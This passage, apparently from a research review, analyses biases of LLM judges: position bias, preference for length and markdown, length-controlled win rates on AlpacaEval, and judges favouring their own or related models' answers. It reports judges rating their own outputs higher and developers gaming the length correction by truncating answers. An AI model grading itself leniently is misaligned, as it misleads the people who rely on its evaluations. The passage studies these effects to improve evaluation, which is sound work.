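Norman and colleagues provide the broadest recent figures, from 21 judges on MT-Bench. The net slot preference, or how far the first slot's win rate is from 50%, ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. The median was 0.045, which without ties would mean one slot wins 54.5% of the verdicts. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 were both at 0.004. If these two judges use a causal mask and a position encoding, as nearly all language models do, training can offset most of the imbalance, at least on this benchmark.

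Size and release date don't reliably predict an individual judge's bias. GPT-5.4 had a net preference of 0.083, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini only 0.013. Norman and colleagues had predicted values below 0.05 for GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro because these models can reason at length before they answer, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro had a value that low. The researchers had switched reasoning off to keep the judges comparable, so this was a weak test of whether reasoning reduces the bias.

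Older and smaller open models do much worse. In the four-family study by Awuni and colleagues, the judges picked the first answer 77.8% of the time, and their verdicts flipped on 55.4% of all pairs when the order changed. The flip rate was 42.1% for Qwen 2.5, 47.3% for Llama 3.1, 53.4% for Yi 1.5 and 78.8% for Gemma 2. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports a similar spread on 1,120 answer pairs, with inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of pairs for Llama 3 8B, 44.4% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. These figures are not strictly flip rates, because they also count changes from a win to a tie.

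A judge's position bias on one task may not carry over to another. On MT-Bench, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an unremarkable net preference of 0.041. On the news summaries in *BayesJudge*, it favoured the second slot by 794 to 1. If it judged all 1,000 pairs in the study's sample, that amounts to a net preference of about 0.40, roughly ten times the MT-Bench figure.

GPT-4o-mini's position bias may even change direction. On the same summaries, it chose the second slot in both orders on 273 pairs and the first slot in both orders on 27. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), however, the first answer won on 21 of 29 questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and on 17 of 29 with GPT-4.1-mini. That sample is small, and the better answer may often have come first, so these counts don't by themselves show that position caused the wins.

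No study has isolated the reason for Haiku's two results. Both the prompts and the material differed. A judge of summaries reads a news article and then two short texts that cover the same events, whereas MT-Bench pairs often come from models of very different ability. The difference in material probably matters, because position bias depends heavily on how close the two answers are.

### Why close pairs flip

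In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected more than 150,000 judgments from 15 judges on 22 tasks, with answers from about 40 models. The gap in quality between the answers strongly affected position bias, but the length of the prompt's parts had only a weak effect. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes from this work that the bias is strongest when the gap is small and the judgment is ambiguous.

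The statistical model in *BayesJudge* makes the reason easy to follow. Let $\theta$ be the strength of a judge's preference for answer A over answer B, and let $\beta$ be its bias towards the first slot. The log-odds that A beats B, which are the logarithm of the probability that A wins divided by the probability that B wins, are

$$\ell_{AB} = 2\theta + 2\beta \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ell_{BA} = 2\theta - 2\beta$$

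when A comes first and when B comes first. Positive log-odds mean that A is the likelier winner. The likelier winner changes with the order only if $\beta$ is larger than $\theta$, ignoring signs. The same bias can therefore decide most verdicts on a set of near-equal answers and almost none on a set with clear winners.

The study estimates $\beta$ at −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A negative value means the judge favours the second slot. When two summaries are equally good and the judge does not call a tie, these values imply that the judges pick the second one about 55%, 76% and 99% of the time, respectively. The statistical model simplifies by assuming that a judge has the same bias on every pair, and Haiku's MT-Bench result suggests that its estimate does not hold outside summaries.

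Whether two answers are close also depends on the judge. When Norman and colleagues moved from MT-Bench to JudgeBench, where the judge has to work out which answer is objectively correct, the median flip rate of 16 judges rose from 9% to 17%. The rate rose from 7.7% to 25.3% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 12.7% to 38.0% for GPT-4o-mini, but fell by about two fifths for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These last two judges also agreed best with the JudgeBench labels, with kappas of 0.875 and 0.841, compared with 0.283 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.325 for GPT-4o-mini. Plausibly, a judge that can solve the problem may find one answer plainly wrong, while a judge that can't solve it sees two similar answers and has little besides their order to distinguish them.

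Position bias is hardest to avoid when a benchmark compares leading models, which is where precision matters most. Their answers are often nearly equal in quality, so a judge's slight preference for one position can decide many of the comparisons.

### Judging both orders

The standard remedy is to run every comparison twice, with the answers swapped, and to accept a winner only if both verdicts agree:

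| Winner when the plain answer comes first | Winner when the bulleted answer comes first | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | Plain wins |
| Bulleted | Bulleted | Bulleted wins |
| Plain | Bulleted | Tie (first slot won twice) |
| Bulleted | Plain | Tie (second slot won twice) |

Zheng and colleagues used this rule in 2023. Awuni and colleagues use a version that averages each answer's two results, so a win in one order and a tie in the other together earn 0.75 of a point.

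Swapping cancels the net slot preference because each answer occupies each slot once. A judge that always picks the first answer produces nothing but ties, and neither generator gains. The equations for $\ell_{AB}$ and $\ell_{BA}$ show the same thing for a judge that also responds to content. Adding them removes the bias and subtracting them isolates it:

$$\theta = \frac{\ell_{AB} + \ell_{BA}}{4} \qquad \beta = \frac{\ell_{AB} - \ell_{BA}}{4}$$

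If the judge sees the answers in only one order, we can estimate the sum $\theta + \beta$ but not either term separately, however much data we collect in that order.

Swapping the order cancels the bias but also shrinks real preferences, and the shrinkage grows with the bias. For a pair with $\theta = 1$, a judge without position bias would choose answer A 88% of the time. With Haiku's estimated bias of −2.35, A wins only 6% of the time when it comes first and 99.9% of the time when it comes second. The verdict on nearly every such pair flips when the order is swapped and becomes a tie, so A's average score is only 0.53. With GPT-4o-mini's milder bias, A's average score would be 0.83, close to the 0.88 from an unbiased judge.

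The log-odds themselves would keep the information. In the Haiku example they are −2.7 and +6.7, which sum to 4, and dividing by 4 gives the original $\theta$ of 1. A developer needs the probabilities behind the verdicts to compute this, and Norman and colleagues note that most providers in their study do not release them.

These ties narrow the gaps between generators on a leaderboard. Suppose a judge flips on 55.4% of pairs, as the panel of Awuni and colleagues did, and one generator wins 70% of the remaining pairs. Counting each tie as half a win, its overall score is 0.554 × 0.5 + 0.446 × 0.7 = 0.59, so a 70–30 lead on the stable pairs becomes a 59–41 lead overall. The recorded ties also include both pairs of equally good answers and pairs where the judge's position bias outweighed its preference for one answer.

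Agreement between the two orders is weak evidence that a verdict is right. A judge that chose at random would pick the same answer in both orders for half the pairs, and a judge that always chose the longer answer would do so for all of them. Swapping the order doesn't remove any bias towards features of the answers themselves, such as their length, their formatting or the fact that the judge wrote them.

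Judging each pair in both orders also doubles the number of judge calls. Covering every order takes far more calls when a judge ranks several answers at once, since four answers have 24 orders and eight have 40,320. Choosing each pair's order at random and judging it once avoids the extra calls. Over many pairs, this stops the bias from favouring either generator, but the individual verdicts remain as biased as before, which matters if they are used as training data.

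### Making attention neutral to order

In 2024, Wang and colleagues tried to remove the cause of position bias. Their method, PINE, changes the judge's attention step and needs no further training. It lets the tokens of each answer attend to the other answer, but keeps the causal mask within each answer because word order still matters there.

PINE then replaces the positions of the answers. While the model processes an answer's tokens, PINE treats that answer as the last one in the prompt. For the text that follows the answers, it computes, without position encoding, how strongly each answer matches that text and puts the better match closer. None of these steps uses the original order, and the researchers prove that if a model applies them in every layer, its output is the same for both orders. When they added up the match scores of an answer's tokens instead of averaging them, longer answers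 got higher totals and the position bias turned into a length bias.

On the reasoning questions in RewardBench, PINE raised the accuracy of Llama 3 70B from 78.9% with randomly ordered answers to 87.6%, above two versions of GPT-4 on the September 2024 leaderboard. Wang and colleagues report gains of 8 to 10 points for most models on these questions, but these figures overstate the improvement. Without PINE, Llama 3 70B scored 87.8% when the better answer always came first and 80.3% when it always came second. A random mix of the two orders should therefore score about 84%, not 78.9%, which reduces the gain to 3.5 points. For Llama 3 8B, the same calculation gives a baseline of 73.2%, and PINE scored 73.4%, so almost none of the reported 8-point gain remains. Across the whole benchmark, most of the reported gains were between 1 and 3 points, and Qwen 1.5 72B got slightly worse.

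PINE took about twice as long as an ordinary comparison, so it saves no time over judging both orders. Its advantage is that it returns one verdict where judging both orders may produce a tie. But it requires access to the model's internal calculations, so developers can't use it with judges that a company offers only as an online service.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes training judges with a reward for a correct verdict and an additional reward for giving the same verdict in both answer orders. Direct scoring removes the rival answer from the prompt, but Xu and colleagues find that the order in which a rubric lists its score levels can still sway the judge.

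## Why do judges reward length and formatting?

Judging each pair of answers in both orders does not correct a preference for length or layout. The usual explanation is that judges learn this preference in training. People who compare answers often pick the longer or tidier one, models learn from those choices, and developers then use the same models as judges.

### How length gets into the reward

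Developers of chat models commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two answers to a prompt and pick one. The developers then train a reward model, which gives each answer a number $R$, to predict these choices:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

In a last step, reinforcement learning shifts the chat model towards answers with high rewards.

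Length doesn't appear in the formula, but a reward model can use it to predict the choices better. Suppose raters pick the longer answer 55.7% of the time. A reward model whose only input is which answer is longer would predict best by adding ln(0.557/0.443) = 0.23 to the longer answer's reward. This bonus is the same whether the raters liked length itself or the extra facts that came with it.

The figure of 55.7% comes from WebGPT, a set of human preferences between long answers to questions. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models on WebGPT and two other datasets, and measured how closely the rewards for eight answers to the same prompt followed their length:

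| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Longer answer preferred | Correlation of reward with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human raters | 55.7% | 0.72 |
| Stack | Upvotes on technical answers | 59.6% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | A model prompted to write good and bad replies | 63.1% | 0.67 |

The training data favour longer answers only slightly, but the reward models' scores correlate strongly with length. On most training pairs, the models never became confident that either answer was better. When they did, they usually favoured the longer answer, even on pairs where the dataset's label favoured the shorter one. Length was apparently the easiest pattern to learn from choices that the models otherwise predicted poorly.

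Balancing the data did not reliably solve the problem. The researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On WebGPT, the correlation with length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

Reinforcement learning then made the answers longer, from an average of 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT. When Singhal and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

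They also replaced the reward model with a simple formula that gave the highest reward to answers of a target length. On WebGPT, simulated raters built on OpenAI models preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the learned reward model. On RLCD, the figures were 64% for the length formula and 63% for the learned reward model.

### From writing long answers to rewarding them

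These experiments are strong evidence that preference training can teach a model to write longer answers, at least for the 7-billion-parameter models of 2023. They are weaker evidence that it teaches a judge to prefer longer answers, because Singhal and colleagues did not test their trained models as judges. A model that writes long answers could still mark down padding in someone else's. A direct test would train two copies of a model, one on ordinary preferences and one on preferences balanced for length, and compare their verdicts on the same pairs of answers.

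A model might also learn to favour length before any preference training, because in ordinary text the fuller treatment of a subject is often the better one. The judging prompt can encourage this preference too. The default prompt from the 2023 MT-Bench study lists depth and level of detail among the qualities to consider.

The same route could explain a preference for headings and lists, but the evidence is thinner because Singhal and colleagues studied only length. Some indirect support comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares chatbots' answers with those of a baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the benchmark's developers at first made no correction for length or style because human raters showed similar biases on their data. This shows that human ratings can contain such a bias, but not that training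 passed it on to judges.

### Why recent length figures disagree

Soumik and Norman and colleagues tested five of the same judges and got results that seem impossible to reconcile. The second column below gives Soumik's bias score on the expanded answers, with positive values for a preference for the longer text. The third gives the share of pairs on which the judge preferred a complete answer to a version cut to about 40% of its length, and the last gives the correlation between length and verdict on MT-Bench:

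| Judge | Preference for longer text (Soumik) | Complete answer chosen (Soumik) | Length correlation (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | 0.0035 |

To hold the facts constant, Soumik instructed Gemini 2.5 Flash to expand answers without adding factual content, which lengthened them from an average of 64 words to 178. A judge that prefers the longer text is therefore probably rewarding elaboration. Of the recent designs, this one fits the definition of length bias most closely.

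It has two weaknesses, though. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the intended expansion came out shorter than the original. Soumik scored the pairs by measured length, so in those 16 the text counted as longer was the original. The baseline test also used only one order, with the longer text first in 34 pairs and second in 16. A judge that always picked the first answer would therefore score (34 − 16)/50 = +0.36.

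Position is unlikely to explain Llama's result, because Llama scored +0.56 in a run that used both orders and a more detailed prompt. Claude scored +0.14 in that run, up from −0.12. The original −0.12 means Claude preferred the shorter text on only six more pairs than the longer one, which could easily be chance. Claude's result is better evidence of little or no length bias than of a preference for short answers. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) also concludes that properly prompted judges do not consistently favour longer answers.

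Norman and colleagues use the ordinary answers in MT-Bench, so they do not hold the content constant. Correlating length with verdicts requires turning "A", "B" and "tie" into numbers, and their definition does not specify how they did this.

The coding matters because they showed every pair in both orders. Take a judge that always picks the longer answer, and a pair with answers of 300 and 100 words:

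| Order | Length of first answer minus second | Verdict | Verdict as a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer first | +200 | A | +1 |
| Longer answer second | −200 | B | −1 |

With this coding, the correlation between length and verdict is 1. But if the analysis kept the original difference of +200 for both orders while still recording the letter, +200 would be paired once with +1 and once with −1. The correlation would then be 0, even for a judge with the strongest possible length bias.

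There is some sign of this kind of cancellation in the values. With 2,391 pairs, the correlation between two unrelated quantities is typically about 0.02 away from zero by chance, but the correlations for all 21 judges are within 0.011 of zero. The judges often agree with one another, so these are not 21 independent results, but an absence of bias would still not normally produce such a tight cluster. The near-zero values are therefore a poor basis for Norman and colleagues' advice that validation with standard pairwise prompts no longer needs to emphasize verbosity bias.

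Ansari and colleagues' results point in the opposite direction. For clinical answers, doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in a ranking of eight. For simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient, the gain ranged from 1.66 places when the judges were given two turns to 3.00 when they were given six. The analysis compares answers to the same question ranked by the same judge, and adjusts for which model wrote each answer and for the answer's position. The effect therefore can't be explained merely by better models writing longer answers.

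But this analysis does not hold the content of an answer constant. A longer clinical answer may name another side effect or explain when to refer the patient, and completeness was one of the judges' five criteria. The 1.31 places therefore combine any length bias with credit that the longer answers deserved. Length also had no consistent relation to self-preference, since models favoured their own answers less when these were longer than usual but favoured their own conversations more when those were longer.

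The large gain in the clinical study and Claude's score near zero are therefore compatible. A judge with no length bias could rank longer answers higher because they contain more, while giving no extra credit for padding.

### Using human verdicts as the control

Another way to control for content is to compare the judge's choices with human preferences. In *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks*, Wei, He and colleagues (2024) define position and length bias through a judge's accuracy in matching human choices. For example, a judge might match people on 90% of the pairs where they chose the longer answer, but on only 70% of those where they chose the shorter one. Relative to the human choices, that judge would be biased towards longer answers. This method would not detect any preference for length that the judge shared with the human raters.

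*AudioJudge* (2025) applies a similar idea to models that judge recorded speech. It takes pairs of spoken chatbot answers rated a "tie" and counts how often a judge picks the longer one. Every judge preferred longer answers more often than chance would explain. The bias hardly affected the ranking of the competing systems, because ties made up only about 20% of the data and no system benefited consistently. Length bias matters more on a leaderboard where some systems always write more than others.

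### Formatting the same content

Soumik found much larger effects for formatting than for length. The test used 50 questions, each with one answer in markdown, a simple markup that produces headings, bullets and bold type, and another with the same content in plain prose. Each pair appeared in both orders, so position cannot account for the average scores. A score of +1 means that the judge always preferred markdown:

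| Judge | All topics | Mathematics | Creative writing | Markdown chosen on the 30 pairs that people also judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.25 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.40 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | 0.00 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.10 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.45 | 53% |

Claude had no preference for longer text, but it picked the markdown version of every mathematical answer, whichever version came first. A judge's length bias is evidently a poor guide to its formatting bias. GPT-4o's formatting bias was low on average, but it preferred markdown in factual and mathematical answers and prose in creative writing.

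Layout can help a reader follow a proof or find a line of code, so Soumik compared the judges with two human annotators, one of whom was Soumik. The annotators picked the markdown response 63% and 50% of the time, an average of 57%, and agreed on only 53% of the pairs. Soumik excluded a third volunteer, who had picked the first response every time.

The sample is small, and Soumik puts the margin of error at about 13 percentage points. Even a true human rate of 70% would be well below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97%. Llama's 73% looks closer to the human rate because Llama called many pairs ties. It chose prose in only 3% of pairs.

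The comparison is less informative about how strongly a judge prefers markdown, because a judge can turn a slight preference into nearly identical verdicts, while a person with the same preference will choose differently from one pair to the next. The strength of the preference matters little for a leaderboard. If two generators give equally good answers and only one uses headings, a judge like Gemini 2.5 Pro will pick the one with headings almost every time.

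### Length-controlled win rates

On AlpacaEval, developers could raise a model's score by asking it to write more. GPT-4 Turbo writes the baseline answers to the benchmark's 805 instructions and also acts as the judge. For each instruction, it estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better than the baseline's, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own standard answers was 64.3%, compared with 22.9% when they told it to be as concise as possible.

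Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models wrote answers of equal length. They first fit a regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\Big(\frac{\Delta L}{\mathrm{sd}(\Delta L)}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

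Here $m$ is the tested model, $b$ is the baseline and $\sigma$ again turns a number into a probability. The $\theta$ terms are the two models' general strengths. $\Delta L$ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and dividing it by its standard deviation puts it on a common scale. The tanh function flattens for large differences, so going from one standard deviation longer to two raises its value only from 0.76 to 0.96. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how much length affects the verdict. The last term allows for instructions that are harder or easier for the baseline, with $\gamma_x$ as the difficulty of instruction $x$.

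The second step sets $\Delta L$ to zero, which removes the length term, and averages the new predictions over all instructions:

$$\text{win rate}_{LC} = 100 \cdot \text{mean}_x\; \sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)$$

Suppose a model has a strength term of −0.80 and a length coefficient of 1, and its answer to one question is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. If the instruction term is zero, the sum is −0.80 + 0.76 = −0.04 and the predicted chance of winning is 49%. Without the length term, the chance is 31%, so the extra length had made a weaker model look almost equal to the baseline.

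The correction narrowed the range for GPT-4 Turbo from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, from 15.8% to 30.2%, moving it up 20 places on the leaderboard. A Mistral-based model from Snorkel, whose answers were about 28% longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places. The ranking's correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the evidence for this improvement is only suggestive (p = 0.07).

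Developers can also try to exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, keeping only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression could then attribute the losses to short length and predict a high win rate at equal length. This raised the score from 3.7% to 25.9%. A mild penalty on large values of $\phi$ reduced it to 12.2%.

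The method also needs answers of varied length from every model, and *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check for this. Suppose a model's answers are always so much longer than the baseline's that the tanh is close to 1. A strength of −0.80 with a length coefficient of 0.76 then predicts the same verdicts as a strength of −0.04 with a coefficient of 0. The corrected win rate is 31% in the first case and 49% in the second, and we can't tell from the data which is right. The penalty on $\phi$ favours the second, so a model whose answers are always long may keep much of its advantage.

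Length-controlled win rates also remain somewhat sensitive to length in ordinary use. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that the length-controlled win rate of a model based on Llama 3 8B varied between 23% and 29%, depending on the length it was told to aim for.

### When a longer answer deserves to win

The main objection to correcting for length is that longer answers can be better because they contain more information. A reply that explains the tidal pull and gives the length of the Moon's orbit and a useful example may need three paragraphs. The coefficient $\phi$ captures everything that tends to accompany length, so setting the length term to zero can remove credit for that content as well as for padding. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the reader wants to compare the models as if their answers were equally long.

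Some evidence supports the objection. All five of Soumik's judges usually recognised when a short answer was incomplete. In Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT experiments, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons with that model's ordinary answers. The model trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. The simulated raters were therefore responding to something besides length, perhaps to how descriptive the answers were.

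Extra content explains only part of the judges' preference for longer answers. Llama and both Gemini judges favoured longer texts even though the expansions were meant to add no facts. The AlpacaEval length correction also brought the rankings closer to human votes, which would be surprising if longer answers had deserved most of the extra credit they received. This second point is weaker because the votes came from visitors to Chatbot Arena, who may also be swayed by length and polish.

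The reverse test keeps length fixed and changes the content. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) does this for vagueness, with one rewriting prompt that produces a broad answer touching on many aspects without detail, and another that turns it into a specific answer of about the same length. If a judge prefers the vague version, length can't be the reason, but the judge may be rewarding breadth as if it were substance.

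Many questions have no single right answer length. A student revising for an exam and a child asking about the Moon need different amounts of detail. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* proposes stating the desired length in the question, so that a judge can treat an overlong answer as a failure to follow instructions.

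## Why do judges favour their own answers and those of related models?

A judge can see how long an answer is and whether it has headings, but the prompt normally hides who wrote it. Even so, all eight judges in the clinical study by Ansari and colleagues ranked their own unnamed answers higher than other judges did. Researchers have proposed four main explanations:

| Explanation | Why the judge favours its own answer | What should follow if this is the cause |
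|---|---|---|
| Real quality | The answer is better | The preference disappears between equally good answers |
| Self-recognition | The judge detects that it wrote the answer | The preference changes when the judge attributes the answer to someone else |
| Familiarity | The judge finds the text easy to predict | Any easily predicted text gains, whoever wrote it |
| Shared standards | The model writes and grades by the same idea of a good answer | The preference is strongest where there is no settled right answer |

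More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and they are hard to separate because a model's own text is usually both easy for it to predict and a good answer by its criteria.

### Better answers and shared mistakes

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with known right answers to check models as both generators and judges. Stronger models preferred their own answers more often, but much of this preference was correct because their answers were better. Harmful cases, in which a judge preferred its own wrong answer, persisted mainly on questions that the judge handled badly as a generator.

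Some of these harmful cases can occur without favouritism. A model that has wrongly learned that the Moon doesn't turn on its axis will mark that claim as correct in any answer, including its own. This fits Roytburg and colleagues' finding that judges are often almost as lenient towards another model's wrong answer as towards their own.

Real quality can't fully explain the preference, because it remains in studies that keep the answer fixed and change the judge. In the four-family study by Awuni and colleagues, it ranged from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. They compared this preference with the gaps between neighbouring models in AlpacaEval's top ten in May 2026. Eight of the nine gaps were smaller than the average family preference of 6.7 points, and the median gap was 1.09 points. Family preference and AlpacaEval win rates are different quantities, but a bias of this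 size could matter when models are close.

### Does the judge recognise its own text?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) ran the best-known test of self-recognition in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarise news articles, then showed each model its own summaries paired with ones by another model or a person. In separate prompts, they asked the model which summary it had written and which was better. They showed every pair in both orders and averaged the model's confidence in its own summary. Without special training, GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from the others with 73.5% accuracy.

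Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using 500 articles. Both models reached over 90% accuracy, and their preference for their own summaries rose roughly linearly with their ability to recognise them. The researchers took this as evidence that recognition causes self-preference, but acknowledged that a correlation can't prove it.

They also fine-tuned copies of the models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the summaries' length or number of vowels. These copies fell on the same line relating self-recognition to self-preference, which suggests that the link is not an artefact of training on recognition. But recognition and preference would also move together without such training if both depended on a third factor. The evidence from individual pairs of summaries is also mixed. After training on one of the two news datasets, the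 rank correlation between recognition and preference rose from 0.41 to 0.74 for GPT-3.5 but fell from 0.73 to 0.58 for Llama 2.

Perceived quality is a good candidate for the third factor. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) asked models the same two questions about summaries, chat answers, safety-related answers and code. When the models saw two texts side by side, their two answers were closely related, with an R² between 0.61 and 0.89 depending on the type of text. Models tended to claim whichever text they rated higher, which St. Amand and colleagues call the quality heuristic. They were therefore good at "recognising" their own text next to a weaker model's, but did worse than chance next to a much stronger model's.

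Panickssery and colleagues checked whether the stronger self-preference arose because fine-tuning had improved the models' writing. Judges slightly preferred the summaries from before the training, which rules out that explanation. The finding doesn't rule out another reversed cause, that a model claims a summary as its own because it already rates it highly.

Many models apparently have some ability to recognise their own text that the quality heuristic doesn't explain. St. Amand and colleagues estimated how well each model would recognise its own text against that of a generator with the same rating from human voters. In the side-by-side test, 21 of 23 model configurations scored above 50%, and for 17 of them the margin of error excluded chance.

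Pombal and colleagues examined whether recognition matters when judges apply a checklist. They asked nine open-weight judges whether each output was their own, and then split the judges' own outputs by the reply. The figures below are the ratios of false passes defined earlier, so 1 means that a judge is no more lenient towards its own failures than towards those of unrelated models:

| Benchmark | Judge claims the output | Judge disowns the output |
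|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 1.16 | 1.09 |

Pombal and colleagues conclude that self-preference differs sharply depending on whether a judge recognises an output as its own, especially for code. The quality heuristic could also explain this result. If a judge claims code as its own because it looks correct, the claimed group will contain the most convincing failures, which the judge is also most likely to pass by mistake. The disowned group will contain the obvious failures. The ratio would then be high in the claimed group and low in the disowned group even if the judge had no self-preference. Splitting other models' outputs by whether the judge claims them would help to separate the two explanations.

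Training experiments give stronger evidence that a model's ability to recognise its own text can affect its judging. St. Amand and colleagues fine-tuned three models to recognise their own text and had them rank answers on AlpacaEval before and after. After training on pairs of chat answers, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers an average of 0.76 places higher, and Qwen 3 30B ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Llama 3.1 8B, however, ranked its own answers lower after five of its seven training runs.

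They also trained models to identify another model's text as their own. After GPT-OSS 20B learned to do this with Qwen's answers, it ranked them 1.14 places higher. After Qwen learned to do it with GPT-OSS 120B's answers, it ranked those 0.33 places higher. Each judge's preference shifted towards the text it had learned to identify as its own, so the training did more than make the judges better at noticing style in general.

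It is less clear that the judges favoured this text *because* they took it to be their own. Training rewarded GPT-OSS for picking the answer that looked like Qwen's, and the model may have kept picking such answers when the question changed from "which is yours?" to "which is better?". The experiment is also weak evidence of how much recognition contributes in judges without this training.

### Telling the judge who wrote the answer

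Another way to test self-recognition is to name the author in the prompt. If the score depends on which author the judge attributes the text to, changing only the name should change the score.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the main experiment, each model chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 instead of writing anything itself. Each element was a single sentence describing an event, character, setting or style. The models then rated these selections from 1 to 7 for originality, depth, coherence and whether the story would be worth telling.

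The researchers paired each judge's own selections with other models' selections that the judge had scored almost equally without labels. They then showed the judge every selection one at a time, once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points over the "other" label. Whether the label was true made no significant difference.

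All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the "other" label. Compared with their scores without labels, six judges scored "own" selections higher and "other" selections lower. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their scores for "own" selections, while GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for "other" selections. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores for both, but more for "other" selections.

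The label also affected the scores of full research proposals, which another model had first rewritten in a uniform style. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points on a 10-point scale and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12.

Ansari and colleagues got the opposite result when they added the generators' names to the clinical answers. On the same 200 questions, judges' average preference for their own answers fell from 1.24 positions without names to 1.15 with them. This reduced the bias by about 8%, and the 95% interval for the drop is 0.04 to 0.15 positions.

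Differences in how the answers were labelled could explain the conflict. A label such as "your own selection" directly identifies the judge as the author, while "GPT-5.6 Terra" does so only if the judge connects that name with itself. Real names also carry reputations. Chae and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Saraf and colleagues (2025), in which the name Claude tended to raise scores and the name Gemini tended to lower them.

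A model's reputation can also affect Answer Rank Bias, the measure in the clinical study, because the measure depends partly on how outside judges rank the answers. Claude Opus 5 had almost no room to rank its own answers higher. If its name led the other judges to rank its answers higher, its measured bias would fall without any change in its own behaviour. Claude Opus 5 is the only judge whose individual drop in measured bias remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. This explanation would account for part of the result, but the study does not report enough to confirm it.

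In a 2024 study, Panickssery and colleagues swapped the author labels on pairs of summaries, with mixed results. On one dataset, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary wrongly labelled as their own. The swap made no clear difference to their choices on the other dataset, or to Llama 2's choices on either.

Labels can therefore bias a judge, which is a risk in any pipeline that tells a model it is reviewing its own draft. But self-preference also occurs without labels. In the clinical study, the bias was at least as large when the judges saw no names, so hiding authorship is a weak safeguard.

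### Is the judge's own text easier to predict?

The familiarity explanation does not require the judge to identify the author at all. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the text, and $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens. A model writes by choosing tokens to which it assigns a high probability, so its own text tends to have low perplexity.

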